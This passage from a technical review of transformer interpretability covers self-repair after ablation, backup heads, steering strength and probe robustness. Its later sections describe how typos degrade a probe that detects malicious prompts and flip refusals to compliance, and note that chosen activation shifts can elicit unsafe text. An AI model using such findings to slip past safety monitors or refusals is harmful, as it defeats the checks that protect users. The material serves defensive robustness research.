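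For now, "revision" is a safer description than "error correction", because the evidence shows that layers selectively undo part of what neighbouring layers wrote, but not that this part was wrong.

### Plateaus without adjacent-layer correction

GPT-2 has activation plateaus but no adjacent-layer correction, so plateaus can't depend on that correction. The Phi models seem to be a second example, since Janiak and colleagues saw stable regions in them too. They also weaken any link between adjacent-layer correction and tolerance of hardware faults. If Phi-3.5-mini resembles the Phi models that Patrawala and colleagues examined, something else must explain its tolerance of early faults.

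The reason for the absence is unknown, but Patrawala and colleagues suggest dropout, a training method that randomly switches off part of a network's activations, because both GPT-2 and Phi-3 apply it after their attention and MLP blocks. This is plausible, since a layer can't reliably correct a neighbouring layer's errors if training keeps removing parts of its own output. Training two otherwise identical models, one with dropout and one without, would test this explanation.

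GPT-2's layers could still remove perturbations despite this absence, because cosine similarity between neighbouring layers detects only removal by the next layer, and only if it is common enough to affect the average. Many later layers could each remove a little, which would fit the gradual sharpening of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large.

OLMo 7B would allow a cleaner comparison within a single model. Its plateaus sharpen during training, and adjacent-layer correction has not yet appeared 5% of the way through. If the plateaus are already clear at that checkpoint, they form without adjacent-layer correction even in a model that later develops it.

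## What happens when a component is removed

Removing a whole attention head or layer creates a large, structured error. A mechanism that rounds away small false readings would not correct it, but later components often compensate for part of the loss. This self-repair therefore needs a separate explanation.

### What a head adds and what its removal costs

A component's direct effect is what its output adds to the score of the correct token if nothing else in the model changes. Researchers calculate it by multiplying the output by the model's final weights for that token, with the last normalisation step held at its usual scale. The total effect is the change in the score when they ablate the component and let all later layers respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

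self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE the change in the component's direct effect.

Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 1.4. The self-repair is −1.4 − (−2.0) = 0.6, or 30% of the direct effect. The formula gives the same 0.6 whether a later head that used to add nothing now adds 0.6, a later head that used to subtract 0.6 stops, or the final normalisation scales up everything that is left.

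Plain redundancy doesn't count as self-repair. If five heads each add 0.4 to a logit and one is removed, the logit falls by 0.4, which is that head's full direct effect. The model may still answer correctly, but no other component has compensated for the loss.

The formula is also not very informative about early heads, which mostly work through later layers and have almost no direct effect. Removing an early head can disrupt the components that depend on it, which makes the measured self-repair negative.

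### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identifies the attention heads GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three of these heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. On average, the correct name's logit is 3.56 higher than the other name's. Knocking out all three name movers reduced this margin by only 5%.

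Other heads had taken over the copying. Wang and colleagues used the term "backup name movers" for the eight heads with the largest direct influence after the knockout. In the intact model, four of them already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and the other two favoured "John".

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for backup heads by measuring how much more damage removing a head does once the name movers are gone. Their score ranked a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examines only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure dropped to about 40%, so the response depends on which heads are missing. When they removed the name movers but held the selected heads at their normal outputs, the margin dropped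 sharply, which shows that the change in these heads sustains the answer.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally lowered the score of the top answer, also lowered it less after the ablation.

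In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits. The paper's 92% figure for layer 23 of 32 is the share of variation in the response explained by a linear fit to the lost direct effect, not the share of logits restored. At that layer, almost all of the response came from MLP blocks subtracting less.

McGrath and colleagues distinguish repair from erasure using a small model in which one component writes a value x and a later component responds to it. In erasure, the later component writes the negative of whatever the first one wrote, so their sum is zero whether or not the first is removed. In repair, the later component writes nothing while x is present and writes x itself when the first component is removed. Removing the first component leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but in erasure the output never contained x.

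### Heads that stop suppressing the answer

Besides the name movers, Wang and colleagues had found two heads that lower the correct name's score. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explained what one of them does on ordinary web text. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love", and suppressing it helps the model predict "war". This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

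In the names task, the two heads suppress "Mary" because the name movers predict it. Without the name movers there is less to suppress, and the two heads account for 39% of the self-repair. When the name movers copy a name, suppressing heads attend to it more, while backup heads attend to it less. McDougall and colleagues also deleted the part of the name movers' output that directly raises "Mary". Most backup heads contributed about as much as before, so some other signal must control them.

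Release from suppression explains why an ablation has a smaller effect than expected, but it restores nothing. If a suppressor cancels 0.6 of the 2.0 logits in the earlier example, the two heads together add 1.4 in the intact model and nothing after the ablation. With a backup head, the total is 2.0 in the intact model and still 0.6 after the ablation. The suppressor does reduce the difference between the damaged and intact runs from 2.0 to 1.4, but it reduces the genuine signal by the same fraction, so this isn't error correction by the definition used here.

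### Partial and noisy repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models running on ordinary text, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They used a million tokens for most of the smaller models. For each head, they measured how much later layers made up for the loss, averaged over the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. Later layers partly compensated for the loss of many heads, but the amount varied widely between tokens. On some tokens there was almost no compensation, and on others the correct token's logit rose when the head was removed.

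Part of the repair came from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its length. Removing a head that points partly along the stream makes the stream shorter, so the factor falls to S′ and everything left gets larger. For a head in the last layer with no components after it, the change is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

If the logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has responded. Some of this gain doesn't affect the prediction, because the logits of rival tokens grow too. A rival logit of 5 rises to 5.1, so the correct token's lead falls by 0.31.

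Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a removed head's direct effect on average. They treat the figure as rough because they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to keep extreme values from dominating the average. Normalisation is not error correction, because no layer has written anything that counteracts the perturbation.

In the last MLP layer, a few neurons accounted for much of the repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Llama-7B, the most helpful of the layer's 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of the direct effect in over 40% of cases. Such neurons often lowered the correct token's score in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation, another case of release from suppression. The most helpful neurons also varied with the prompt, and in Pythia-160M no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens. But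 picking the most helpful neurons after the fact exaggerates their importance, because many others changed slightly in both directions and their effects mostly cancelled out.

### Deleting whole layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. The main exception was deleting the first layer, which was catastrophic, as *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had also found. In Pythia, swapping the last two layers did similar harm. For middle layers, swapping did less damage than deleting, so a layer can still do useful work when it runs before the layer that normally precedes it.

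Lad and colleagues suggest that residual connections let training build many short paths that each contribute to the output. If each contribution is small, losing one path changes little. This would be redundancy, since no other path would need to respond. They measured only the model's outputs, so their experiments show that the model tolerates the loss but not how much of that tolerance comes from repair.

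It is also unclear whether other components compensate for the loss of induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has already seen. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that they do not. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that ablating the five strongest induction heads removed only 3.6% of the benefit of repetition in GPT-2 Large and 4.7% in GPT-2 Medium, but as much as 63.7% in another model. In GPT-2 Large, these five heads belong to a group of 184. The others may have increased their contributions after the ablation, or they may already have been providing most of the benefit.

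### Repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the names task again to compare six Pythia models of different sizes. They weakened or removed the heads that retrieve the correct name until each model had lost about 0.8 logits of direct effect. They then measured how much each part of the model contributed to the response. The table gives their results for three sizes, in logits. The last column is the loss in the second column minus the four responses.

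| Model | Direct effect removed | Less suppression | Other attention heads | MLP blocks | Normalisation | Loss at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

The two smaller models ended up with a slightly larger margin than before the damage, while the largest recovered only about a third of its loss. The 410M and 1B models reached nearly the same result by different means, even though they come from the same family and were trained on the same data. The 410M model relied mainly on release from suppression, and the 1B model mainly on a single backup head.

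The decline is partly because larger models have less suppression to release. The suppressing heads cancel about 25% of the margin in the 410M model but only 5% in the 12B model. But the larger models still have useful backup heads. When Gupta and colleagues held the most helpful ones in the 12B model at their normal outputs, the loss grew by 0.30 logits, although the attention heads' net response had been only 0.07. Other heads may have changed in the opposite direction and cancelled much of the help, but Gupta and colleagues have not tested this.

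Meta's OPT models showed a similar decline. But these results all come from one task with template sentences, and a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model recovered about 70% of the loss on a different task, so model size is probably not the only factor.

Self-repair can follow damage other than ablation. Gupta and colleagues also rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, using a deliberately poor method. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct effect, but the margin fell by only 0.54.

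### Backup or release

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that release explains self-repair in general. The researchers asked four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues gradually varied the signal in these neurons on a scale they call the dose, λ. At λ = 1 a neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between the two.

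A backup that switches on only after a serious loss would stay flat at first and then rise. The later components mostly followed a straight line instead:

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where E is a component's contribution to the verdict, own is the part that doesn't depend on the dose, and γ is the slope. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero. For 52 of these the slope was negative, which means that they supported the verdict more as the signal weakened. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the responses at doses in between fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test on the names task followed such a line, all with negative slopes.

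This is good evidence against a sudden switch, but it doesn't show that every response is a release. A component with own = 0 and γ = −0.6 subtracts 0.6 in the intact model and nothing at λ = 0, which is release. One with own = 0.6 and γ = −0.6 adds nothing in the intact model and 0.6 at λ = 0, so it is a backup that comes on gradually. Both have the same negative slope, so the slope alone can't be used to distinguish them. Ahmad and colleagues feature components that oppose the verdict in the intact model, but they also report others with no clear effect there.

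Most of the evidence for real backups comes from GPT-2 small. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names. These heads also copy names in some ordinary text. Both findings fit iterative inference, the idea that several layers can do the same job and a later one does less if the job is already done. Rushing and Nanda also added heads' own output to their input, and some heads then wrote less, as iterative inference predicts. If the idea is right, training would not have to prepare the model for missing heads.

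It is less clear how a backup head's input changes when a name mover is missing. In Pythia, Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output only from the backup heads' input, and the backup response vanished. The missing output must therefore also act through other components.

Backup heads come closest to error correction. Regardless of why they developed, they write the missing name into the stream and move its score back towards the normal value. However, they get the name by rereading the prompt, not by repairing a damaged activation. The measurements also cover only a few tokens' scores, so much of the perturbation may remain in other directions.

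### The role of dropout

Self-repair does not require dropout. DeepMind trained Chinchilla without dropout, and it still showed the Hydra effect. The Pythia models, also trained without it, have backup heads. Wang and colleagues had suspected that GPT-2 developed its backup heads because of dropout, since a model trained that way benefits from having several ways to produce an answer.

Dropout may strengthen self-repair. GPT-2 withstands the loss of a layer better than Pythia does, and Lad and colleagues name dropout as a possible reason, but GPT-2 also has fewer parameters in each layer, which could also explain the difference. Copy suppression is weaker in Pythia than in GPT-2, but the two models differ in more than dropout. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that models trained without dropout were easier to edit, as we would expect if dropout spreads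 information over more components. None of these studies measured self-repair in two models that differ only in dropout.

McGrath and colleagues offer a more speculative explanation for backups in models trained without dropout. If training updates occasionally break a component, a model with backups would lose less performance, so training might favour backups. They have no direct evidence for this "natural dropout".

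Redundancy from dropout counts as error correction only if later components respond when a component is removed. If redundant copies just keep running in parallel, the network tolerates the removal without correcting for it. GPT-2 has backup heads but no correction between adjacent layers, so if dropout matters, it may encourage backup heads and hinder adjacent-layer correction.

### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

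The measured repair depends on what the experimenter puts in the missing component's place. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, replacing a head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three different names. This average kept the grammatical information and removed any indication of which name was correct. They avoided zero ablation because later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, and removing that constant does damage unrelated to the task.

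Resampled ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another text. The replacement has a realistic size but brings in the other text's content, so the result depends on which text the experimenter chooses. McGrath and colleagues therefore averaged over 15 replacements for each prompt.

Zero ablation tends to exaggerate the role of normalisation. Rushing and Nanda compared the three methods on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, again using the tokens where the head mattered most. Normalisation enlarged the remaining contributions on 100% of these tokens after zero ablation, 98.75% after mean ablation and 90.66% after resampling. Zeroing another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, although the head had been supporting that token. Only normalisation could have caused this, because no attention or MLP block comes after that head. However, one head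 in GPT-2 small gave similar results with all three methods. Experimenters can avoid the problem by holding the normalisation scale fixed.

Ahmad and colleagues point out that the standard ablations also remove different amounts of signal from different prompts. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 for a true statement and 2 for the matching false one. Setting the neuron to the midpoint, 4, removes the signal. Setting it to 0 gives the true statement a dose (the multiple of its original signal that remains) of −2, which overshoots even the false statement's value. The false statement gets a dose of +2, which doubles its signal. Mean ablation comes closer to a dose of 0 on average but can miss it widely for a single pair. If the activations are 7 and 5 and the overall average is 4, the true statement again gets a dose of −2.

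A component that responds in proportion to the dose will then seem to repair a lot on one prompt and do harm on another, which may explain some of the noise Rushing and Nanda saw. In the experiments by Ahmad and colleagues, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. This doesn't contradict the much larger role Rushing and Nanda found, because swapping a neuron's value for its opposite doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream vector.

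Estimates from different studies are hard to compare, even for the same heads. Removing GPT-2 small's three name mover heads reduced the logit margin by 5% when Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, and by 11% when Gong and colleagues set the heads to zero. The margins before ablation also differed, at 3.56 and 2.57 logits, so the type of ablation may not be the only reason the estimates differ.

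## What error correction means for ablation, steering and probes

### Repaired components

Self-repair makes a component look less important under ablation than it is. Suppose head A directly adds 2.0 to the correct token's logit and head B adds 1.0. If later components restore 70% of A's contribution and none of B's, ablating A lowers the logit by 0.6 and ablating B lowers it by 1.0. Ranking the heads by ablation effect puts B first, although A contributes twice as much in the intact model.

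The total effect alone does not reveal this, so an experimenter should measure the direct effect as well. If a late component's total effect is well below its direct effect, something is making up for the loss. Repeating the ablation while holding suspected backups at their normal outputs shows whether they are responsible, and holding the final normalisation fixed rules out a change of scale as the cause. Early components have almost no direct effect, so only the test with fixed backups is useful for them.

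Which effect matters depends on the purpose. To explain how the intact model reaches an answer, we need to know what each component normally contributes, including any contribution that a backup could replace. To remove a harmful capability, we need the total effect, and if it is small, the capability is still there. To shrink a model by pruning, we also need the total effect, but we have to measure it with all the pruned components removed together. If two heads back each other up, removing both may make the model answer wrongly even though removing either one alone has little effect.

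### Damage and repair in different layers

A similar problem arises when a prompt contains typing errors, the model fails, and someone wants to know which layers are responsible. In August 2026, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, compared three ways to answer this:

- Sensitivity is how far the errors move a layer's activations. They averaged the activations over all tokens and took the cosine distance between the clean and damaged runs.
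- Causality is the share of failed answers that become correct when clean activations replace the damaged ones at that layer.
- Capacity for repair is how much accuracy the model gains from a small trainable adapter in a window of five layers.

The three measures pointed to different layers. In Phi-3.5 and Llama 3, the two models in the main comparison where patching worked reliably, the rank correlation between sensitivity and causality was between −0.72 and −0.88. Because neighbouring layers are so similar, each correlation is based on only three to five effectively independent points.

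Patching restored the most answers in layers 1 to 8 of Phi-3.5 and in layer 1 of Llama 3, but the method is biased towards early layers. A clean activation at an early layer gives every later layer a clean input, while a patch near the output can't change what earlier layers have already stored for use at later tokens.

Labiosa and colleagues tested repair by training adapters on damaged maths problems paired with correct solutions. The table shows how much each adapter changed accuracy on damaged problems, in percentage points.

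| Model | First five layers | Next five | Early middle | Middle | Late middle | Last | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | −1.4 | −0.9 | −5.3 | −3.5 | −0.1 | +0.2 | −8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.6 | −4.0 | −7.8 | −3.4 | −0.3 | +0.3 | −13.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | −2.5 | −6.4 | not tested | −2.7 | +0.4 | +1.1 | −9.9 |

Most of the adapters made the models worse. Labiosa and colleagues argue that an early adapter also disturbs how later layers process undamaged text, and they confirmed that adapters changed the activations of clean prompts in every layer after the window. This can't be the whole explanation, because an adapter in the first five layers affects the most layers, yet those layers were not the worst place for one in any of the three models. The abstract's claim that adapters do the most damage in the layers flagged by the diagnostics is also too strong. It fits Llama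 3, but in Phi-3.5 the worst window is deeper than the layers where patching works best.

Still, patching is a poor guide to where a repair should go, because it shows where an exact clean activation would help, and a real repair never has one. The last layers were the safest place for an adapter, but the gains there were tiny. On multiple-choice questions, the differences between layers mostly disappeared. The results also depended on how answers were scored. In an earlier test, one Phi-3.5 adapter appeared to raise the score by 7.3 points, but that test cut answers off after 100 tokens. When the model had enough tokens to finish its answers, the same adapter lowered the score by 3.5 points.

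The study also suggests that a shrinking difference is not proof of correction. In Phi-3.5, between 34% and 60% of the initial divergence had disappeared by the last layer. In Llama 3 almost none had, except when the errors were homophones. Yet with three other kinds of typing error, Llama 3 kept 87% to 90% of its correct answers and Phi-3.5 only 60% to 72%, even though Llama 3's final activations had moved about five times as far. Phi-3.5 may have lost useful information along with the disturbance, while much of the remaining difference in Llama 3 was apparently harmless.

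### Choosing a steering strength

Steering can fail because the vector is too short or too long. If an activation is on a plateau, a short vector has almost no effect, and an experimenter may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use that direction. A vector that is too long moves the activation outside the range that later layers normally process, and the model's output becomes incoherent.

A fixed strength can be negligible in one layer and overwhelming in another, because activations differ in length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore expresses the strength α as a fraction of the activation's own length,

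h + α‖h‖v,

where h is the activation and v a direction of length 1, and tests values from 0 to 1. If v is at right angles to h, α = 0.5 turns the activation by 27 degrees and α = 1 turns it by 45. The rough figure of 40 degrees for random directions in GPT-2 small corresponds to α = 0.84.

Researchers who steer with sparse autoencoder features often state the steering strength as a multiple of the highest value a feature reaches on ordinary text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) fixed features of Claude 3 Sonnet at chosen values. At 10 times its maximum, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model describe itself as the bridge. At 5 times its maximum, a feature for addition made the model give 3 as the output of code that multiplies 1 by 2. A feature for errors in code made the model invent an error message at 3 times its maximum and ignore a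 real bug at −5 times its maximum.

In the rounding layer of Hänni and colleagues, a feature's normal strength is enough to switch it on, so steering multiples of 3 to 10 look surprisingly large. This may be because the autoencoder's direction overlaps only partly with the feature the model uses, or because the rest of the prompt works against the change. But these values come from demonstrations, and smaller ones might also have worked, so they don't measure the width of a plateau.

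Such large values can also impair the model's performance. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features of the same model with factors from −20 to 20. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions changed little between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. If these factors are on the same scale as the earlier multiples, the bridge demonstration was well outside that range. Side effects appeared even within it. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%.

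The more recent *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the strength needed for a fixed effect varies between features. The number and closeness of neighbouring directions in the autoencoder partly predict this strength, which in deep layers exceeded the largest value tested. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that uniform steering in Qwen3.6-27B left activations further from their target as the strength rose, up to a distance of about 50 for honesty and 100 for compassion, while the text became less coherent. Two methods that control the shift more closely kept activations within about 15 of the target.

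*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyzes how a language model's output changes as steering strength grows. In the paper's simplified model, most tokens first become more likely and then less likely, and tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than related ones. The concept's overall probability follows an S-shaped curve. Near zero, the average loss rises with the square of the strength, so halving the strength of a weak steering vector cuts the increase in loss to about a quarter. Experiments on eleven language models mostly showed the same patterns.

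In the simplified model, the softmax alone produces the S-shaped curve, because the model turns the steered activation directly into logits, with no layers in between that could correct anything. The curve can still be mistaken for error correction because it looks like a plateau with an edge. A steering vector that does nothing at first and then suddenly works is therefore evidence of correction only if the activations in later layers follow the same curve.

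At very high steering strengths, the output of a transformer no longer depends on the prompt. Normalisation limits what each block can add, so the steering vector eventually outweighs everything else in the residual stream. With a vector for joy at strength 200, the most likely next tokens included "ecstatic" and "laughter". If we measured steering only by counting words related to joy, we would wrongly count this as a success.

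Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the highest steering strength before the output clearly degenerates, then searching below it for the strongest effect at an acceptable loss. An experimenter should also try a vector of the same length built from unrelated activations, to see how much of the effect comes from the vector's length alone.

### Recovery in the generated text

A model can also overcome steering after it has begun to answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (February 2026), McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues asked five models to explain everyday and academic subjects. They added an SAE direction for an unrelated topic at every generated token, and set each direction's strength so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100. Another language model scored the answers and counted a new attempt only when the text explicitly started over,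 for example with "Wait, that's not right".

In one case, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain probability while a steering vector pushed it towards the topic of body positions. It wrote about standing and sitting, said it had made a mistake, and started again with a mostly correct explanation. The score rose from 0 to 75, although the second attempt still mentioned an irrelevant law of optics.

When steered, Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of its answers and improved in 3.8%. The other four models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, started over in at most 1.2% and improved in under 1%. Without steering, none of the 7,892 answers had a restart. Size may be one reason for the gap, but only Llama-3.3-70B showed the effect clearly, and it also differs from the others in training. McKenzie and colleagues also steered it at a relatively earlier layer, chosen partly because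 recovery was easier to see there.

Adding an instruction to stop and return to the subject after any drift raised the share of Llama-3.3-70B's answers with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%, and successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. The model was not steered during this fine-tuning, and training it under steering might work better.

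In this kind of recovery, the model first writes the wrong text, which then becomes part of its input. Correction within a forward pass is different because later layers would have to reduce the steering vector before the model chose its next token. To test whether reading the wrong text is enough, McKenzie and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B the beginnings of derailed answers without steering it. The model started over in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases and succeeded in about 95% of those. In comparable runs with steering, it started over in only 2% to 3% of cases and succeeded in about half of those. The off-topic text can therefore trigger a restart on its own, and the steering vector makes recovery harder.

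McKenzie and colleagues also asked why the model stays on topic after correcting itself, even though the steering continues. Steered text scored 8.7 with nothing before it, 30.4 after a clean on-topic passage, and 54.5 when it was the model's own text after a correction. They conclude that relevant context explains only about half of the improvement. The comparison favours the model's own text, because the sample included only recoveries where the new attempt scored better than the first. Tracking the steering vector through the layers before and after a restart would test more directly whether the network suppresses it.

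People who use steering need to judge whole answers to see both the initial effect and any later recovery. The rates may be quite different in models trained to reason at length, which often correct themselves in writing even without steering.

### Probes and typing errors

A probe can fail on an input that the model handles well. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained a linear probe to recognise malicious prompts from Llama-3.1-8B's last-layer activations at the last token of the user's message. They then added about three small typos to each message, mostly near the end. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, the share of malicious prompts the probe detected fell from 97.4% to 85.4%.

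A language model compared 594 pairs of responses and judged that the tested models had interpreted the damaged prompt as the same request as the original in 94.6% of them. With the small set of errors, between 82% and 96% of responses were also equivalent in substance, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

The model tolerates the typo, but the activations don't show error correction at that token. The activation there turned by 43 to 56 degrees in three different models, and the angle showed no consistent decrease from early to late layers. The effect did fade across tokens, with less than 15% of the rotation remaining ten tokens later. Later tokens draw on many parts of the message, so a single damaged word affects them less. Because the activation at the typo isn't restored, a probe that reads close to it has a problem.

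A more complex classifier at the same position didn't help. It lost 12.5 points, so the choice of token was the problem. David and colleagues therefore compared probes that combine several tokens, on errors near the end and on messages with a typo in every second word. The table shows the change in detection, in percentage points, at the same false-alarm rate.

| What the probe reads | Errors near the end | Errors in every second word |
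|---|---|---|
| Last token only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Average over all tokens, after a small network | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| All tokens, weighted by attention | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| All tokens, highest values only | −0.5 | −3.9 |

Any aggregation method solves the problem when the errors are close together. When they are spread throughout the message, a plain average includes all the damaged tokens. Attention and max pooling can give more weight to the intact ones, but they still lose almost 4 points.

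Two other remedies keep the single-token probe. For errors near the end of the message, training the probe on messages with random typing errors reduced the loss from 12 points to 3.7, and appending a fixed text of about 30 tokens and reading the activation at its end reduced it to 0.6. The system discards this text before the model answers, so it doesn't affect what the user sees.

This probe has more trouble with unfamiliar datasets than with typing errors, so a probe that handles typos may still miss new kinds of attack. When David and colleagues tested it on datasets left out of training, it detected only 38.9% of malicious prompts at the same false-alarm rate, even without typos. The appended text raised this to 47.2%.

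The choice of layer can also make a probe misleading. If the propose-and-reject hypothesis is right, a probe between two layers may detect something the model is about to discard. Comparing probes from several layers would reveal this, and changing the activation along the probe's direction would show whether the model uses what the probe detects.

### Random and chosen perturbations

A network can tolerate large random perturbations and still react strongly to a small one in the right direction, because only a small part of a random vector lies along any one direction that later layers respond to. If those layers respond to a single direction out of 4,096, a push of length 1 along it has about as much effect as a random push of length 64. We can therefore learn very little from tests with random noise about what an attacker or a well-chosen steering vector could do.

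Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, made this comparison with changes to the input. They replaced tokens at the same positions in ordinary text with either random tokens or tokens chosen, using the model's gradients, to raise its loss. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the loss on clean text was 3.92. Replacing up to 5% of tokens raised it to 4.81 with random tokens and 5.38 with chosen ones. Replacing up to 30% raised it to 8.52 and 11.03, respectively. The chosen tokens did more damage in all six models tested, four from the GPT-2 family and two from Qwen2.5.

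The experiment matched the number and position of the changes but not their size inside the network. The chosen tokens may do some of their extra damage by moving the activations further, rather than in a worse direction. Perturbing the activations directly, by the same distance in every condition, would separate the two effects. David and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that small, deliberately chosen shifts in activations can make safety-trained models produce unsafe text. A useful robustness test therefore needs at least three kinds of perturbation: random noise, differences between real activations, and directions found by an optimiser.

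Stability isn't always desirable. A threshold that removes a small false reading will also remove a small steering vector towards honesty. Backup heads that preserve a correct answer after damage could also preserve a behaviour that a developer is trying to ablate. Finlayson and colleagues induced a mistaken refusal in Llama by steering one token, which shows that stability can keep an error in place. McKenzie and colleagues warn that recovery from steering could weaken safety measures as well as attacks, though they tested only steering towards irrelevant topics.

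A stable understanding of the prompt does not guarantee stable behaviour either. In the typing-error study, the models usually still recognised what the user wanted, but their decision on whether to refuse changed in 27 of the 294 pairs of malicious prompts. In 15 of these, the model refused the clean version and complied with the damaged one, mostly when every second word contained a typo.
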